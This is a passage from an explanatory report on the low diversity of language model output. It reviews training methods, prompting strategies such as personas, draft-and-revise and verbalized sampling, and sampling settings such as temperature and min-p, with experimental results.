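| After annotation-anchored training | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| The same model, answering without tags | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |

The method removed about 85% of the gap between ordinary fine-tuning and the base model at the largest model size, and 56% at the middle size. Without the tags, the same model was about as repetitive as an ordinary one (last row), so the variety comes from drawing the tags.

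Quality held up fairly well. The 2.5-billion-parameter model correctly answered 62.3% of the questions in a group of standard tests, compared with 62.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. A language model judged its stories more varied than those of the ordinarily fine-tuned model at the same level of quality. But some of the published samples are muddled, including one that begins with a soaring crime rate followed by a sudden decline "in the medical field".

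The method therefore supports the claim that narrow examples are a cause. It is less practical as a remedy for existing chat models because it has to begin in pretraining. When the researchers added tags only in fine-tuning, most of the benefit disappeared. They also stopped training after supervised fine-tuning, so a later DPO stage might still narrow the models' output.

### Rewarding answers for being different

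Developers can also change the reward in reinforcement learning. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes MoDA, a method that trains one model to play six numbered roles. The prompts differ only in a line such as "You are role 3", so the model has to learn what each role should do.

In training, each role answers the same request, and the answer of role i earns

reward = λ₁ × quality + λ₂ × g × d + penalties.

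Here d is the distance between an answer and the most similar of the other answers, equal to (1 − cosine similarity) / 2. The factor g is 1 if the answer is good enough and 0 if not, so a useless answer gets no reward for being different. λ₁ and λ₂ are fixed weights, and the penalties are for excessive length, switching languages and faulty formatting.

The standard for "good enough" depends on the request. The original model answers it five times, a reward model scores the answers, and the threshold is

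lowest score + α × (highest score − average score).

If the five scores were 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and α were 0.5, the threshold would be 3. That is below the original model's average of 4, so the gate mainly keeps out poor answers, and any further pressure toward quality has to come from the quality term.

Suppose four roles propose the sewing kit, the clothing repair kit, the heated mug and the desk lamp, and all four ideas are equally good. Each kit is 0.09 from its nearest neighbour, while the mug and the lamp are each 0.32 from theirs. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives −1 for each kit and +1 for the mug and the lamp. This makes both roles that proposed kits less likely to propose them again, even though one kit would have been a good addition to the set.

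MoDA raised the average distance between Qwen3-8B's answers by 155.5% on four sets of open-ended tasks, and raised its accuracy on general tests by 10.3 percentage points. When asked for a shade of blue 100 times, the model gave 40 different shades with MoDA, compared with 18 without it.

The model behaves as usual when a request has no role number, which is convenient for factual questions. But thousands of people who each ask for one idea without a role number would presumably still get similar ideas, unless the software gave each of them a role at random.

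Two earlier methods reward difference without using roles. Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) applies DPO to answers that are unusual and above a quality threshold. It was the strongest competitor in the MoDA experiments, with an average distance of 0.274 against MoDA's 0.482. If these distances come from the same tasks as MoDA's 155.5% gain in diversity, DivPO increased diversity by about 45% over the original model and accuracy by about 3 points, both smaller gains than MoDA's.

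DARLING, a form of reinforcement learning, multiplies a quality score by a diversity score. An answer with a quality of 0.9 and a diversity of 0.1 would score 0.09, while a mediocre but unusual answer with a quality of 0.4 and a diversity of 0.5 would score 0.20. MoDA's gate could prevent the second answer from getting any reward for being unusual.

### Several answers to the same prompt

In *PRISM*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) changed the training examples instead of the reward. They collected answers from several teacher models and picked a varied subset for each prompt. For stories, they grouped the candidates into clusters by embedding and repeatedly chose the answer that added the most to the clusters already covered.

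A model that sees several answers to one prompt needs some way to decide which to give. PRISM therefore adds a little random noise to the embeddings of special markers in the prompt, both in training and in use, with the aim that different noise should lead to different answers. These are the results for stories from Qwen2.5-7B, which its developers had already post-trained:

| | Diversity (%) | Quality, out of 100 |
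|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30.2 | 36.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30.9 | 43.7 |
| Varied answers, no noise | 40.1 | 41.8 |
| Randomly chosen answers, with noise | 36.8 | 42.2 |
| PRISM (both) | 41.4 | 51.0 |

Varied answers alone account for nearly all of the gain in diversity, which agrees with the evidence from Olmo 3 and from the stories with 5, 14 or 48 topics. The noise added only 1.3 points of diversity but 9.2 points of quality. On Llama 3.1 8B it added a similar amount of diversity and 4.5 points of quality. It is unclear why noise used to choose between answers would make them so much better. Language models gave the quality scores, so human ratings would be a useful check.

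### Models that are more varied than people

All of these methods assume that a model needs more variety. Skobelev and colleagues questioned that assumption by comparing models with the people whose answers the models were supposed to imitate. They divided the chance that two of a model's answers match by the chance that two people's answers match. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people do, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied.

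Four small chat models were first given questions from three large opinion surveys, along with a description of the respondent. Three of the models were too repetitive, with typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9, while the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was closest to the human level. Each model was then fine-tuned on real people's responses. After roughly 3,000 examples, the typical ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey.

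However, Qwen3.5-2B became more repetitive early in training, reaching a ratio of 2.22 on one survey before it recovered. Fine-tuning a model on a few hundred human answers might therefore reduce the variety of its output.

Skobelev and colleagues compared the structure of Python programs written by four models with that of programs people had written for the same problems. The programs from two Gemma models were less varied than the human ones, and those from two Qwen models were more varied, with ratios of model to human variety from 0.74 to 1.64. Fine-tuning on the human programs moved all four ratios closer to 1, making the Gemma models' programs more varied and the Qwen models' less varied.

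The extra variety of the Qwen models may not have been useful. The human programs had all passed the problem's tests, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python, so some of the models' unusual programs were probably wrong. Experiments with artificial languages avoid this difficulty because the correct probabilities are known exactly. In these experiments too, models that started from random parameters were too varied after very little training data, and mostly too repetitive after that.

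Imitating examples therefore does not inherently make a model repetitive. In the survey and programming experiments, the examples came from many people answering the same question, and the variety of the models' output moved towards that of the group. The equivalent for product ideas would be thousands of people's answers to the same brief, which two teacher models cannot supply however many examples they write.

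## Trials of different prompts

Most users can't retrain a model, but they can change the prompt. The easiest change is to ask for many ideas in one reply instead of sending the same request many times.

### One list or many requests

To measure this effect, Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the typicality account, had people compare two jokes, poems or stories on the same topic and score the pair from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). There were 30 raters and 90 pairs for each kind of text.

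| | One per session | List prompt | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |

Asking for a list made jokes far more varied but barely increased the variety of stories, probably because a list mainly prevents exact repeats. Separate sessions often return the same joke, whereas two stories with the same opening situation already differ in most of their details. The raters, who were told to compare plots, saw less improvement in stories than the embedding measure had shown. With 90 pairs split among three methods, small differences in the table mean little.

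Liu and colleagues tested the same choice on requests from real users. They collected 50 answers per request, using prompts that asked for one answer, for two different answers, or for every answer the model could think of. These are averages for a model picked at random from 18:

| | One answer | Two answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct answers, out of 50 | 13.7 | 18.3 | 27.8 |
| Mean quality, out of 10 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
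| Diversity weighted by quality | 9.9% | 13.2% | 18.1% |

The list gets a much higher quality-weighted score, but its average answer is clearly worse. Quality also falls and becomes less predictable further down a list. Length may be part of the reason, since on another set of prompts the answers in long lists were about a third as long as single answers.

A list therefore suits someone who will read every answer and keep the best, but a user who needs a single answer to use as is will probably do better by asking for only one.

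### Thirty-five ways to ask for student products

Meincke and colleagues kept the list and varied the rest of the prompt. They wrote 35 versions of their request for college products and, for most of them, ran ten sessions of 100 ideas each. The scores are mean cosine similarities within a session, so lower is more varied:

| Addition to the prompt | Mean similarity |
|---|---|
| Draft short titles, revise them, then describe | 0.255 |
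| Persona: an extremely creative entrepreneur | 0.348 |
| Persona: Steve Jobs | 0.368 |
| Plea from a user who will be fired if the ideas are too similar | 0.370 |
| Offer of a $200 tip | 0.374 |
| Threat to turn the model off | 0.375 |
| None (base prompt) | 0.377 |
| Persona: the most boring person alive | 0.383 |
| "Please" and thanks | 0.383 |
| Brainstorming advice from *Harvard Business Review* | 0.387 |
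| Five good example ideas | 0.403 |
| Persona: an entrepreneur | 0.406 |
| Five good example ideas, with their similarity scores | 0.432 |

The pooled student ideas scored 0.243. Apart from the first prompt, very few of the prompts made a useful difference. The scores for the Steve Jobs prompt and the "most boring person alive" prompt differ by 0.015. With 1,000 ideas per prompt, a difference of about 0.01 is statistically significant, but Meincke and colleagues warn against reading much into such small differences.

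Small changes in wording affected similarity as much as a change of persona did, though not always in the expected direction. Adding the words "extremely creative" to the entrepreneur prompt lowered the similarity between ideas from 0.406 to 0.348. Three other prompts combined a persona with a passage demanding bold ideas that nobody had ever thought of. When the researchers added a sentence stressing that the ideas must be diverse and bold, similarity rose for all three: from 0.354 to 0.393 for the creative entrepreneur, from 0.368 to 0.390 for the plain entrepreneur, and from 0.371 to 0.387 for Steve Jobs.

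The worst result came from a prompt that showed GPT-4 five ready-made ideas (a compact printer, a mini vacuum, a solar charger, a seat cushion and noise-cancelling headphones) with a table of how similar they were to each other, and asked for as little overlap as possible. A prompt with the five ideas but no table scored 0.403, so the examples account for about half of the rise over the base prompt. GPT-4 probably imitated them, as people do. The trial did not test feedback on repetition, because nobody told GPT-4 which of its own ideas were too similar.

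One method imitated a team. GPT-4 first produced 30 ideas in each of 40 sessions. The researchers then grouped the sessions in fours, and for each group GPT-4 used a new session to choose ideas from the four lists, make them bolder and combine them into a final ten. The resulting 100 ideas scored 0.393, slightly worse than the base prompt. The comparison puts this method at a disadvantage because its ideas came from ten separate final sessions, which could repeat one another's choices, while each base-prompt list came from a single session in which the model had access to its earlier ideas.

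### Draft and revise

The best of the 35 prompts has three steps, which the model completes in one reply. The model first lists 100 short titles. It then checks whether the ideas are different and bold, and changes those that aren't. Finally, it writes a paragraph about each idea.

Short titles give the model less text to copy when it writes later ideas. The second step lets it replace early ideas after it has written the later ones, which a plain list doesn't allow.

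The score of 0.255, close to the students' 0.243, overstates the prompt's effect for two reasons. The whole procedure did not fit in the context window of gpt4-0314, the model that produced the other lists, so Meincke and colleagues used a newer version, gpt4-1106-preview, for this prompt alone. Some of the gap between 0.377 and 0.255 may come from the change of model. The researchers also discarded about 15% of the runs because GPT-4's output stated that the titles were bold enough and skipped the revision. An ordinary user would have to notice such a failure and start again.

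The sessions of about 1,200 ideas are a fairer test because the researchers used the newer version for both prompts. Draft-and-revise prompting gave less repetitive ideas from the start. Its lead was largest between the 100th and 500th ideas and had disappeared by about the 750th. Meincke and colleagues think that by then the model had used up so much of its stock of ideas that the prompt no longer mattered.

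The prompt helps on a single version of GPT-4, but the gain over a whole session is modest. Repeats made up 11.7% of the ideas, compared with 13.8% for the base prompt, which is about 25 more unique ideas in 1,200. The estimated stock of ideas rose proportionally more, from 3,700 to 4,700, because the mark-and-recapture equation magnifies small differences in repeats.

### A different person in every session

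Deng and colleagues gave each of 99 GPT-4o sessions its own persona and asked for ten fitness products turn by turn. One set of personas was made up of well-known people in the fitness business, such as the founders of Peloton and Lululemon. The other set, drawn at random from a public collection of 200,000 invented people, included a hospice nurse supervisor, a dairy farmer, a cryptographer with a gaming blog and an old lady who loves gossiping about politicians.

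| | Categories in ten first ideas | New categories per further idea | Combinations in all 990 ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no persona | 8.7 | 1.023 | 89 |
| GPT-4o, fitness entrepreneurs | 12.3 | 0.985 | 164 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary personas | 14.1 | 0.875 | 208 |
| People | 14.3 | 1.020 | 208 |

With ordinary personas, the whole pool covered exactly as many combinations as people's ideas did. Deng and colleagues had predicted that the entrepreneur personas would do less well, because such people often appear together in texts and a model may associate them with much the same ideas. On this view, a persona helps by leading the model to unusual ideas, whether or not the real person was creative.

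This result fits with the poor performance of the Steve Jobs persona. Meincke and colleagues gave all ten sessions of a trial the same persona and measured diversity within each session. A single persona can't make sessions differ from each other, and Deng and colleagues found that personas didn't increase diversity within a session either. Ordinary personas lowered the slope (the number of new categories per idea), presumably because every idea in a session has to suit the same person, such as a dairy farmer.

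The same trade-off appeared in newer models, often more sharply:

| | First ideas, no persona | First ideas, ordinary personas | Slope, no persona | Slope, ordinary personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.7 | 14.1 | 1.023 | 0.875 |
| gemini-3.1-pro-preview | 9.1 | 14.1 | 0.895 | 0.680 |
| gpt-5.6-sol | 4.2 | 13.1 | 0.992 | 0.816 |

Without personas, nearly all gpt-5.6-sol sessions began with similar ideas, and adding personas tripled the range of first ideas. The choice of persona mattered less than it had for GPT-4o. In both newer models, fitness entrepreneur personas produced as wide a range of first ideas as ordinary personas, though ordinary personas still produced more combinations over all ten ideas (198 against 172 for gpt-5.6-sol).

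### Personas and revision together

If personas make sessions differ more from one another, and draft-and-revise prompting makes the ideas within each session more varied, combining the two should produce the most diverse ideas. Deng and colleagues tested this with a version of the prompt that asked for ten one-sentence ideas. The table gives the number of category combinations covered by 830 ideas from 83 GPT-4o sessions. Ideas from 83 people covered 196 combinations.

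| | No persona | Ordinary personas |
|---|---|---|
| Ten ideas, turn by turn | 85 | 190 |
| The same ideas, revised afterwards | 103 | 203 |
| Draft-and-revise prompting, all ten in one reply | 152 | 240 |

The combination beat people by 22%, and it also beat them with the newer models. In the full sets of 99 sessions, gpt-5.6-sol reached 263 combinations and the Gemini model reached 274, compared with 208 for people.

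It is less clear that drafting and revising caused the improvement, because the sessions in the bottom row also produced all ten ideas in one reply, while those in the top row produced them one at a time. Deng and colleagues did not include a plain request for ten ideas at once as a control. Telling the model the number of ideas in advance may help by itself, as it seemed to when o3 wrote poems.

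The middle row comes from a check in their appendix, where GPT-4o was given its own ten finished ideas and told to make them bolder and more different. Without personas, this produced 18 of the 67 extra combinations in the bottom row. With personas, it produced 13 of the 50, and the improvement in the slope (from 0.875 to 0.930) could be due to chance. Revision alone therefore seems to explain about a quarter of the gain. The check may slightly understate the effect of revision, because the model started from complete sentences, which could keep it close to its first ideas, whereas the full method is meant to start from titles.

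The prompt told the model to draft titles and review them, but also to return only the finished ideas. GPT-4o does not reason privately before it answers, so if it returned only the ideas, it never wrote the titles and had no draft to revise. The gain would then have come from the request for ten bold and distinct ideas in a single reply. Meincke and colleagues' prompt did not forbid writing out each step. The persona version also asked the model to consider what the persona would value and how that person would change each idea.

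The draft-and-revise prompt raised the slope in every model, from 1.023 to 1.354 for GPT-4o, from 0.992 to 1.410 for gpt-5.6-sol and from 0.895 to 1.204 for the Gemini model. Its effect across sessions was less consistent. The range of first ideas hardly changed for GPT-4o (8.7 to 9.3 categories), nearly doubled for gpt-5.6-sol (4.2 to 8.3) and shrank for Gemini (9.1 to 7.1). So if a company's employees all use this prompt, each might get a better list, but the first ideas on their lists might still be much alike.

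### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues recommend a version of verbalized sampling that gives the model a standing instruction to write five possible responses to every query, state a probability for each, and sample at random from the full distribution. In a variant, the instruction is to sample from the tails of the distribution, where each response has a probability below 0.10. The user then makes an ordinary request, such as "Write a short story about a bear."

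In one of the paper's examples, a model was asked in three separate sessions for a story that begins "Without a goodbye". Each time, it wrote that Elara had vanished and that her side of the bed was cold. With verbalized sampling, the stories were about an email from a childhood friend who was moving to Patagonia, the last star in the universe going out, and a disc jockey who collapsed in the middle of a song.

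Verbalized sampling raised diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level of repeated sampling for poems, stories and jokes. Zhang and colleagues measured diversity with embeddings, using 30 texts per prompt from each method. Collecting these took six calls to the model with verbalized sampling and 30 with repeated sampling. The gain in diversity was 1.5 to 2 times as large for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as for the smaller models of the same families. Lowering the probability limit in the prompt increased diversity further, so users can roughly control how varied the texts are.

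They also applied the method to each training stage of Tulu 3, whose poems had become far less varied during post-training. With verbalized sampling, diversity stayed at around 30% after every stage of post-training. After DPO, this was 66.8% of the base model's level, compared with 23.8% for single requests. This is good evidence that post-training leaves much of a model's variety intact but makes it hard to reach with a simple request. Some diversity was still lost, all of it from supervised fine-tuning.

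Part of the reported gain comes from asking for five answers per reply instead of one. A plain list, without probabilities, had already raised the diversity of poems by a factor of 1.6 and that of stories by 1.3. In the human ratings, adding probabilities to the list raised scores by 0.08 points for jokes, 0.32 for poems and 0.30 for stories.

A more practical test points the same way. Zhang and colleagues had two models write 1,000 mathematics problems with each prompting method, trained smaller models on the problems, and tested them on three sets of competition-level questions:

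| Source of the training problems | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 32.8% |
| Single requests | 30.6% |
| List prompt | 34.3% |
| Verbalized sampling | 36.1% |
| Verbalized sampling over several turns | 37.5% |

Training on problems requested one at a time made the models slightly worse than no extra training. Asking for a list of problems instead raised scores by 3.7 points, and asking for probabilities as well raised them by another 1.8.

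### Does the probability do anything?

Liu and colleagues compared verbalized sampling directly with their request for all possible answers, and decided to leave it out of their main experiments because it did no better. They tested each form of the prompt with and without probabilities. In one form, the user's message simply ended with a request for every answer the model could think of. The other put the request in a standing instruction and asked for each answer inside its own tag, as Zhang and colleagues do. The scores are quality-weighted diversity after 200 answers, on NoveltyBench's hand-written prompts:

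| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Request in the user's message | 24.8% | 26.1% |
| The same, with probabilities | 19.6% | 23.8% |
| Request in a standing instruction, with tags | 16.9% | 24.6% |
| The same, with probabilities | 17.5% | 25.5% |

Asking for probabilities helped slightly in one form of the prompt and hurt in the other. For GPT-4o, the form mattered much more than the probabilities. The simplest prompt did best with both models. Results were mixed on questions with a fixed list of answers, such as countries in North America. After 50 answers, asking for probabilities had raised Llama's coverage from 72% to 79% in the tagged form but lowered GPT-4o's from 90% to 84% in the plain form.

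The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because their prompts and scoring differed. Liu and colleagues describe their tagged prompt as the original one, but it asks for all possible responses instead of five, and it leaves out the option of asking for improbable ones. These differences could matter because a model that gives five answers at a time must start afresh six times to produce 30, while one long list starts only once. Each new start is likely to bring back the same common answers, so there is more repetition for an instruction to reduce. Zhang and colleagues also scored distance between embeddings, which ignores quality, while Liu and colleagues gave little credit for a distinct but poor answer.

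Both results fit the earlier argument that stated probabilities should bring a model closer to the frequencies of its training text without adding variety to a list. Zhang and colleagues checked this with 40 questions that each had at least 20 correct answers. Compared with the other prompts, verbalized sampling gave answers in proportions closer to those in a large collection of web text and covered more of the correct answers, with almost no wrong ones. Matching these proportions is useful for simulating survey responses, but someone looking for unusual products has no reason to want ideas such as hampers to appear as often as they do in ordinary text.

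A stated probability, such as 0.08, is text that the model has written, and it has no direct connection to the probabilities from which the software draws tokens. A user can still make use of a list by having a computer, rather than the model, pick an idea from it at random. If thousands of people each ask for one idea, most will get the same one. If each instead asks for 20 and picks this way, that idea will come up only one time in 20, whether or not the prompt asks for probabilities. The 20 ideas may be much the same for everyone, so this works best combined with personas.

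### Several prompts, several models

Another way to add variety is to combine lists from different prompts. Meincke and colleagues compared the first 50 ideas from several of their prompts and found little overlap. They recommend taking a smaller list from each of several prompts and pooling the results, which needs no special technique.

Careful selection can also make a set of ideas much more diverse. Starting from one random idea, a program repeatedly added whichever idea raised the average similarity least, until it had 100. The resulting set had an average similarity of 0.144, far below the students' 0.243. This figure is a rough limit rather than a fair comparison, since the students' ideas went through no such selection, and a program that considers only distance will readily select nonsense. But a milder version, in which the program chooses only among ideas that someone has already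 judged to be good, would be easy to run.

The sources can also be different models. Liu and colleagues found that no model was best for every request. The best on average, a very small Olmo model, scored 23.8% on requests from real users, but choosing the best of the 18 models for each request would have scored 33.0%. Five leading commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored between 18.8% and 21.5%, and none of them dominated the others either.

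To capture some of that potential, the researchers trained a router, a program that selects a model to answer each request. Their best version has one small classifier per model. Each model processes the request, and its classifier uses the resulting internal numbers to predict whether that model will give the best set of answers. The router scored 26.3%, gaining 2.5 of the 9.2 points available. It picked the best model for only about a quarter of the requests.

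The router did no better than the best single model on NoveltyBench's hand-written prompts, which it had not seen in training (39.3% against 38.6%, a difference within chance). When it chose two models and took half of the answers from each, it scored 42.2%, against 38.3% for a fixed pair. A router also has to be trained on the type of prompt it will be used with. One trained on prompts that asked for all the answers at once scored 14.8% when the models gave one answer at a time, while the best single model scored 18.5%.

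Most people have no router and would just ask a few chatbots. A small test with ten requests gives a hint of what they could expect, with the total always fixed at 50 answers:

| Number of models sharing the 50 answers | Best models for each request | Models chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.4% | 20.9% |
| 2 | 36.1% | 21.9% |
| 5 | 35.7% | 22.9% |
| 10 | 33.4% | 24.3% |
| 18 | 24.3% | 24.3% |

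Liu and colleagues conclude that mixing more than two models doesn't help. This holds for someone who knows which models suit the request, because each model they add is weaker than the ones before. Without that knowledge, spreading the request over more models raised the score, up to about ten models (right-hand column), although the test used only ten requests, too few to trust the exact figures.

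### Quality and cost

Neither the trial of 35 prompts nor the persona trials included ratings of quality. A request for bolder ideas could well produce some that are stranger but no better, and a persona with no interest in exercise could lead to ideas for products that nobody would buy.

There is some evidence on how these prompts affect the quality of creative writing, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. List prompts and the basic form of verbalized sampling lowered quality somewhat, mostly in smaller models. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of following a complicated instruction while writing. In larger models, two more elaborate forms of verbalized sampling slightly improved quality as well as variety. One asks the model to think first, and the other spreads the request over several turns. Zhang and colleagues advise against asking for too many candidates in a single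 reply, because that lowers quality.

Most of these prompts use few extra tokens. A hundred product descriptions of about 78 tokens each take 7,800 tokens. If each title takes five, writing and then revising 100 titles adds 1,000 tokens, or 13%. A persona adds one line to the prompt. Verbalized sampling adds little for a user who wants all five answers, but a user who needs only one waits and pays for five. The router took two to three times as long as the best single model, mainly because it often chose models larger than the tiny Olmo. Trying all 18 models to find the best one took up to 19 times as long as using the router.

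### What to try

For a single list, it helps to ask for all the ideas in one reply, as titles only, and then to ask the model in a second message to name the titles that are too similar and replace them. A separate message makes it easy to see whether the model revised the list, which it sometimes doesn't. Only the titles worth keeping need descriptions. Personas, tips, threats and sample ideas are better left out, because they do little or make the list narrower. If the new ideas start to repeat old ones, a different prompt or model is likely to help more than another request in the same session. After several hundred ideas, even a good prompt loses its advantage.

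When there are many sessions, whether they belong to one firm or to thousands of users, the first step is to vary their starting points. Software can give each session a different persona, drawn at random from a large set of ordinary ones, and request all the ideas in one reply to offset the narrowing that personas cause. Deng and colleagues suggest that a firm write its own personas around the customers it cares about. A fitness brand might use a mother returning to exercise after giving birth, a physical therapist, a competitive powerlifter and someone in the country with no gym nearby. Comparing only the first idea from each session shows whether the personas differ enough. If most of those ideas are still the same smart jump rope, the personas are too alike, even if the rest of each list is varied.

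## Trials of temperature and other sampling settings

Sampling settings change how the software draws each token from the model's probabilities, without changing the prompt. Four common ones are temperature, top-k, top-p and min-p.

### Four settings applied to one word

Suppose a model is listing student products and has just written "Collapsible", and only six tokens can follow. If p(v) is the model's own probability for token v, the temperature formula given earlier is the same as

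p_T(v) = p(v)^(1/T) / Σ p(w)^(1/T), summed over all tokens w.

The other three settings remove tokens. Each leaves a set S, and the software scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1:

p′(v) = p(v) / Σ p(w), summed over the tokens w in S.

In top-k sampling, S contains the k most probable tokens. In top-p sampling, it contains the most probable tokens, taken in order until their probabilities add up to at least p. In min-p sampling, it contains every token with

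p(v) ≥ b × p_max,

where p_max is the probability of the top token and b is a fraction that the user chooses. The table applies each setting to an invented distribution (all figures are percentages):

| Next token | Model's own, T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | Top-k, k = 3 | Top-p, p = 0.9 | Min-p, b = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| laundry | 50 | 75 | 33 | 57 | 53 | 51 |
| water | 25 | 19 | 23 | 29 | 26 | 26 |
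| desk | 12 | 4 | 16 | 14 | 13 | 12 |
| bike | 8 | 2 | 13 | – | 8 | 8 |
| the | 3 | 0.3 | 8 | – | – | 3 |
| kettle | 2 | 0.1 | 7 | – | – | – |

Doubling the temperature more than triples the chance of a collapsible kettle, which is a real product, but it also more than doubles the chance of "Collapsible the", which is nonsense. Top-k and top-p remove both tokens, while min-p removes only the one for the kettle.

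Unlike the other two cutoffs, min-p has a threshold that moves with the model's confidence. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues proposed the method in *Turning Up the Heat* (2024) and illustrated it with a sentence about rainbows in which the next word should be "light". At a temperature of 3, the probability of "light" fell from 98.3% to 34.4%. Top-p at 0.9 kept so many other tokens that "light" rose only to 38.2%. Min-p kept only "light" (80.9%) and "sunlight" (19.1%).

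When a user combines settings, the order in which the software applies them matters. In the table, min-p with b = 0.1 would remove the two least likely tokens if applied before a temperature of 2, but none if applied after it.

### What a higher temperature does to ideas

*Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2024) tested how temperature, which people often call the creativity setting, affects stories written by Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B, now a very old model. The model wrote 100 stories at each of seven temperatures from 0.001 to 2, and the researchers compared them with the story it writes when it always takes the most probable token. Similarity to that story fell only slightly as the temperature rose, and the ranges for different temperatures overlapped heavily.

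They also had 36 people rate five stories each on five-point scales. Raising the temperature by 1 increased novelty by about 0.31 points and made stories about 0.24 points harder to follow, so going from almost 0 to 2 added roughly 0.6 points of novelty. The test may understate both effects, because the researchers set top-k to 50 throughout, which removed improbable tokens that a high temperature would otherwise allow. The raters also judged novelty against a single story, so their scores don't measure how much the stories differed from each other.

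In their fitness experiment, Deng and colleagues raised GPT-4o's temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 and counted the combinations of category labels in 990 ideas. The count rose from 89 to 97, compared with 209 for people in the same round of labelling. This closed about 7% of the gap, and the difference of eight could easily be noise in the labels. At a temperature of 2.0, the text was so often garbled that they could not categorise it. Prompting with ordinary personas had closed the whole gap at the default temperature.

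Part of the reason is that temperature acts on every token. One unusual draw may be enough to produce a kettle instead of a laundry hamper, but the same setting applies to the other 77 tokens of a typical product description. If each of those draws has a 1% chance of ruining the text, about 46% of such descriptions are left intact, and at 5% only 2% are.

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed verbalized sampling, had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write poems at six temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4. At each temperature, they compared single requests, list prompts and verbalized sampling. Verbalized sampling gave the best balance of diversity and quality with both models, and adjusting the temperature improved that balance further. They report that it also combines well with top-p and min-p. Users can therefore combine a better prompt with a temperature change, but raising the temperature alone works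 less well than improving the prompt.

### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p improves both quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures. Part of their evidence is the accuracy of Mistral 7B, a small model, on graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and school mathematics (GSM8K):

| Test | Temperature | No cutoff | Top-p | Min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 1.0 | 22.8% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
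| Science | 2.0 | 5.8% | 6.5% | 26.3% |
| Mathematics | 0.7 | 29.6% | 36.1% | 35.2% |
| Mathematics | 1.0 | 17.5% | 27.7% | 30.9% |
| Mathematics | 1.5 | 0.0% | 0.7% | 18.4% |
| Mathematics | 2.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.2% |

Min-p clearly prevents a collapse at high temperatures. With min-p at a temperature of 2, the model still gave readable answers to the science questions, but they were no better than guessing, which would score 25% because each question has four options. In mathematics, the best scores came at the lowest temperature, where min-p had no advantage over top-p.

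For diversity, the more relevant evidence is a test in which 54 people rated sets of three stories from Llama 3 70B on scales from 1 to 10. These are the ratings at the settings meant to give high diversity:

| Temperature | Rating | No cutoff | Top-p, p = 0.9 | Min-p, b = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quality | 7.96 | 7.67 | 8.02 |
| 1 | Diversity | 7.66 | 7.04 | 7.74 |
| 2 | Quality | 7.85 | 7.75 | 7.98 |
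| 2 | Diversity | 7.57 | 7.66 | 7.96 |
| 3 | Quality | 6.83 | 7.11 | 7.57 |
| 3 | Diversity | 7.43 | 7.49 | 7.66 |

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reviewed this evidence in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and found serious faults. The original paper left out the ratings for stories with no cutoff, a third of the data, without saying so (Nguyen and colleagues have since added them). Its significance test also pooled all the settings, including one with top-p at 0.1, which almost always picks the most likely token. Stories from that setting got diversity ratings of only about 2, which lowered the top-p average.

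When Schaeffer and colleagues tested the twelve comparisons in the table separately, min-p scored significantly higher in five. After they corrected for the number of tests, the only significant advantage left was in story quality at a temperature of 3, compared with no cutoff. In their written comments, more raters preferred the stories generated with no cutoff than those generated with min-p.

Min-p does have the highest average in all six rows, and a strict correction can hide a small real advantage. The small number of stories is a larger weakness, which Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. Each cell describes a single set of three stories, so a few lucky draws could produce the pattern, and adding raters would not help. The ratings also give little reason to raise the temperature, since tripling it with no cutoff slightly lowered the diversity that people perceived.

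Nguyen and colleagues ran a second human study with different software, longer stories and new settings, and say that it reinforced their findings. From the same data, Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that min-p led only at settings where it scored lower on quality and diversity than it did at other settings, so someone looking for the best stories would not choose them.

The critics also ran a much larger mathematics test, with nine models in base and post-trained versions and 31 temperatures. Trying more settings gives a method more chances of a high score, so they compared each method's best result from an equal number of settings and found that min-p was about as good as the others. They also found that the original creative-writing comparison, which used a language model as judge, reported the higher of two scores for min-p (52.0% rather than 50.1%) and the lower of two for top-p (50.1%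 rather than 50.4%).

The large test measured accuracy, so it did not test the claim about diversity. Nguyen and colleagues had measured both accuracy and diversity in one small model solving school mathematics problems, using 20 combinations of settings for each method. They found that min-p gave more varied correct solutions at a given accuracy. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that min-p may help at high temperatures, where every method does worse than at ordinary ones. Min-p is a sensible precaution for anyone who wants to use a high temperature, but there is no good evidence that it produces more varied ideas at a normal one.

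### Valid tokens in the wrong order

The dispute is about how cutoffs compare with each other, but Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked whether any cutoff could work well. They measured validity, the total probability that a model gives to valid answers, and diversity, the effective number of valid answers as a share of all that exist. When they asked GPT-5.5 for a random city, it nearly always named Valparaíso in Chile, so its validity was close to 100% and its diversity close to zero.

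They trace the problem to two faults in the probabilities for the next token. A token is valid if at least one valid answer can follow it. A model is *order-calibrated* if no invalid token ranks above a valid one. The distribution for "Collapsible" is not order-calibrated because "the" ranks above "kettle". A model is *shape-calibrated* if each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid answers that begin with it. If the five valid tokens each led to the same number of products, each should have a probability of 20%, but "laundry" has 50% and "kettle" has 2%.

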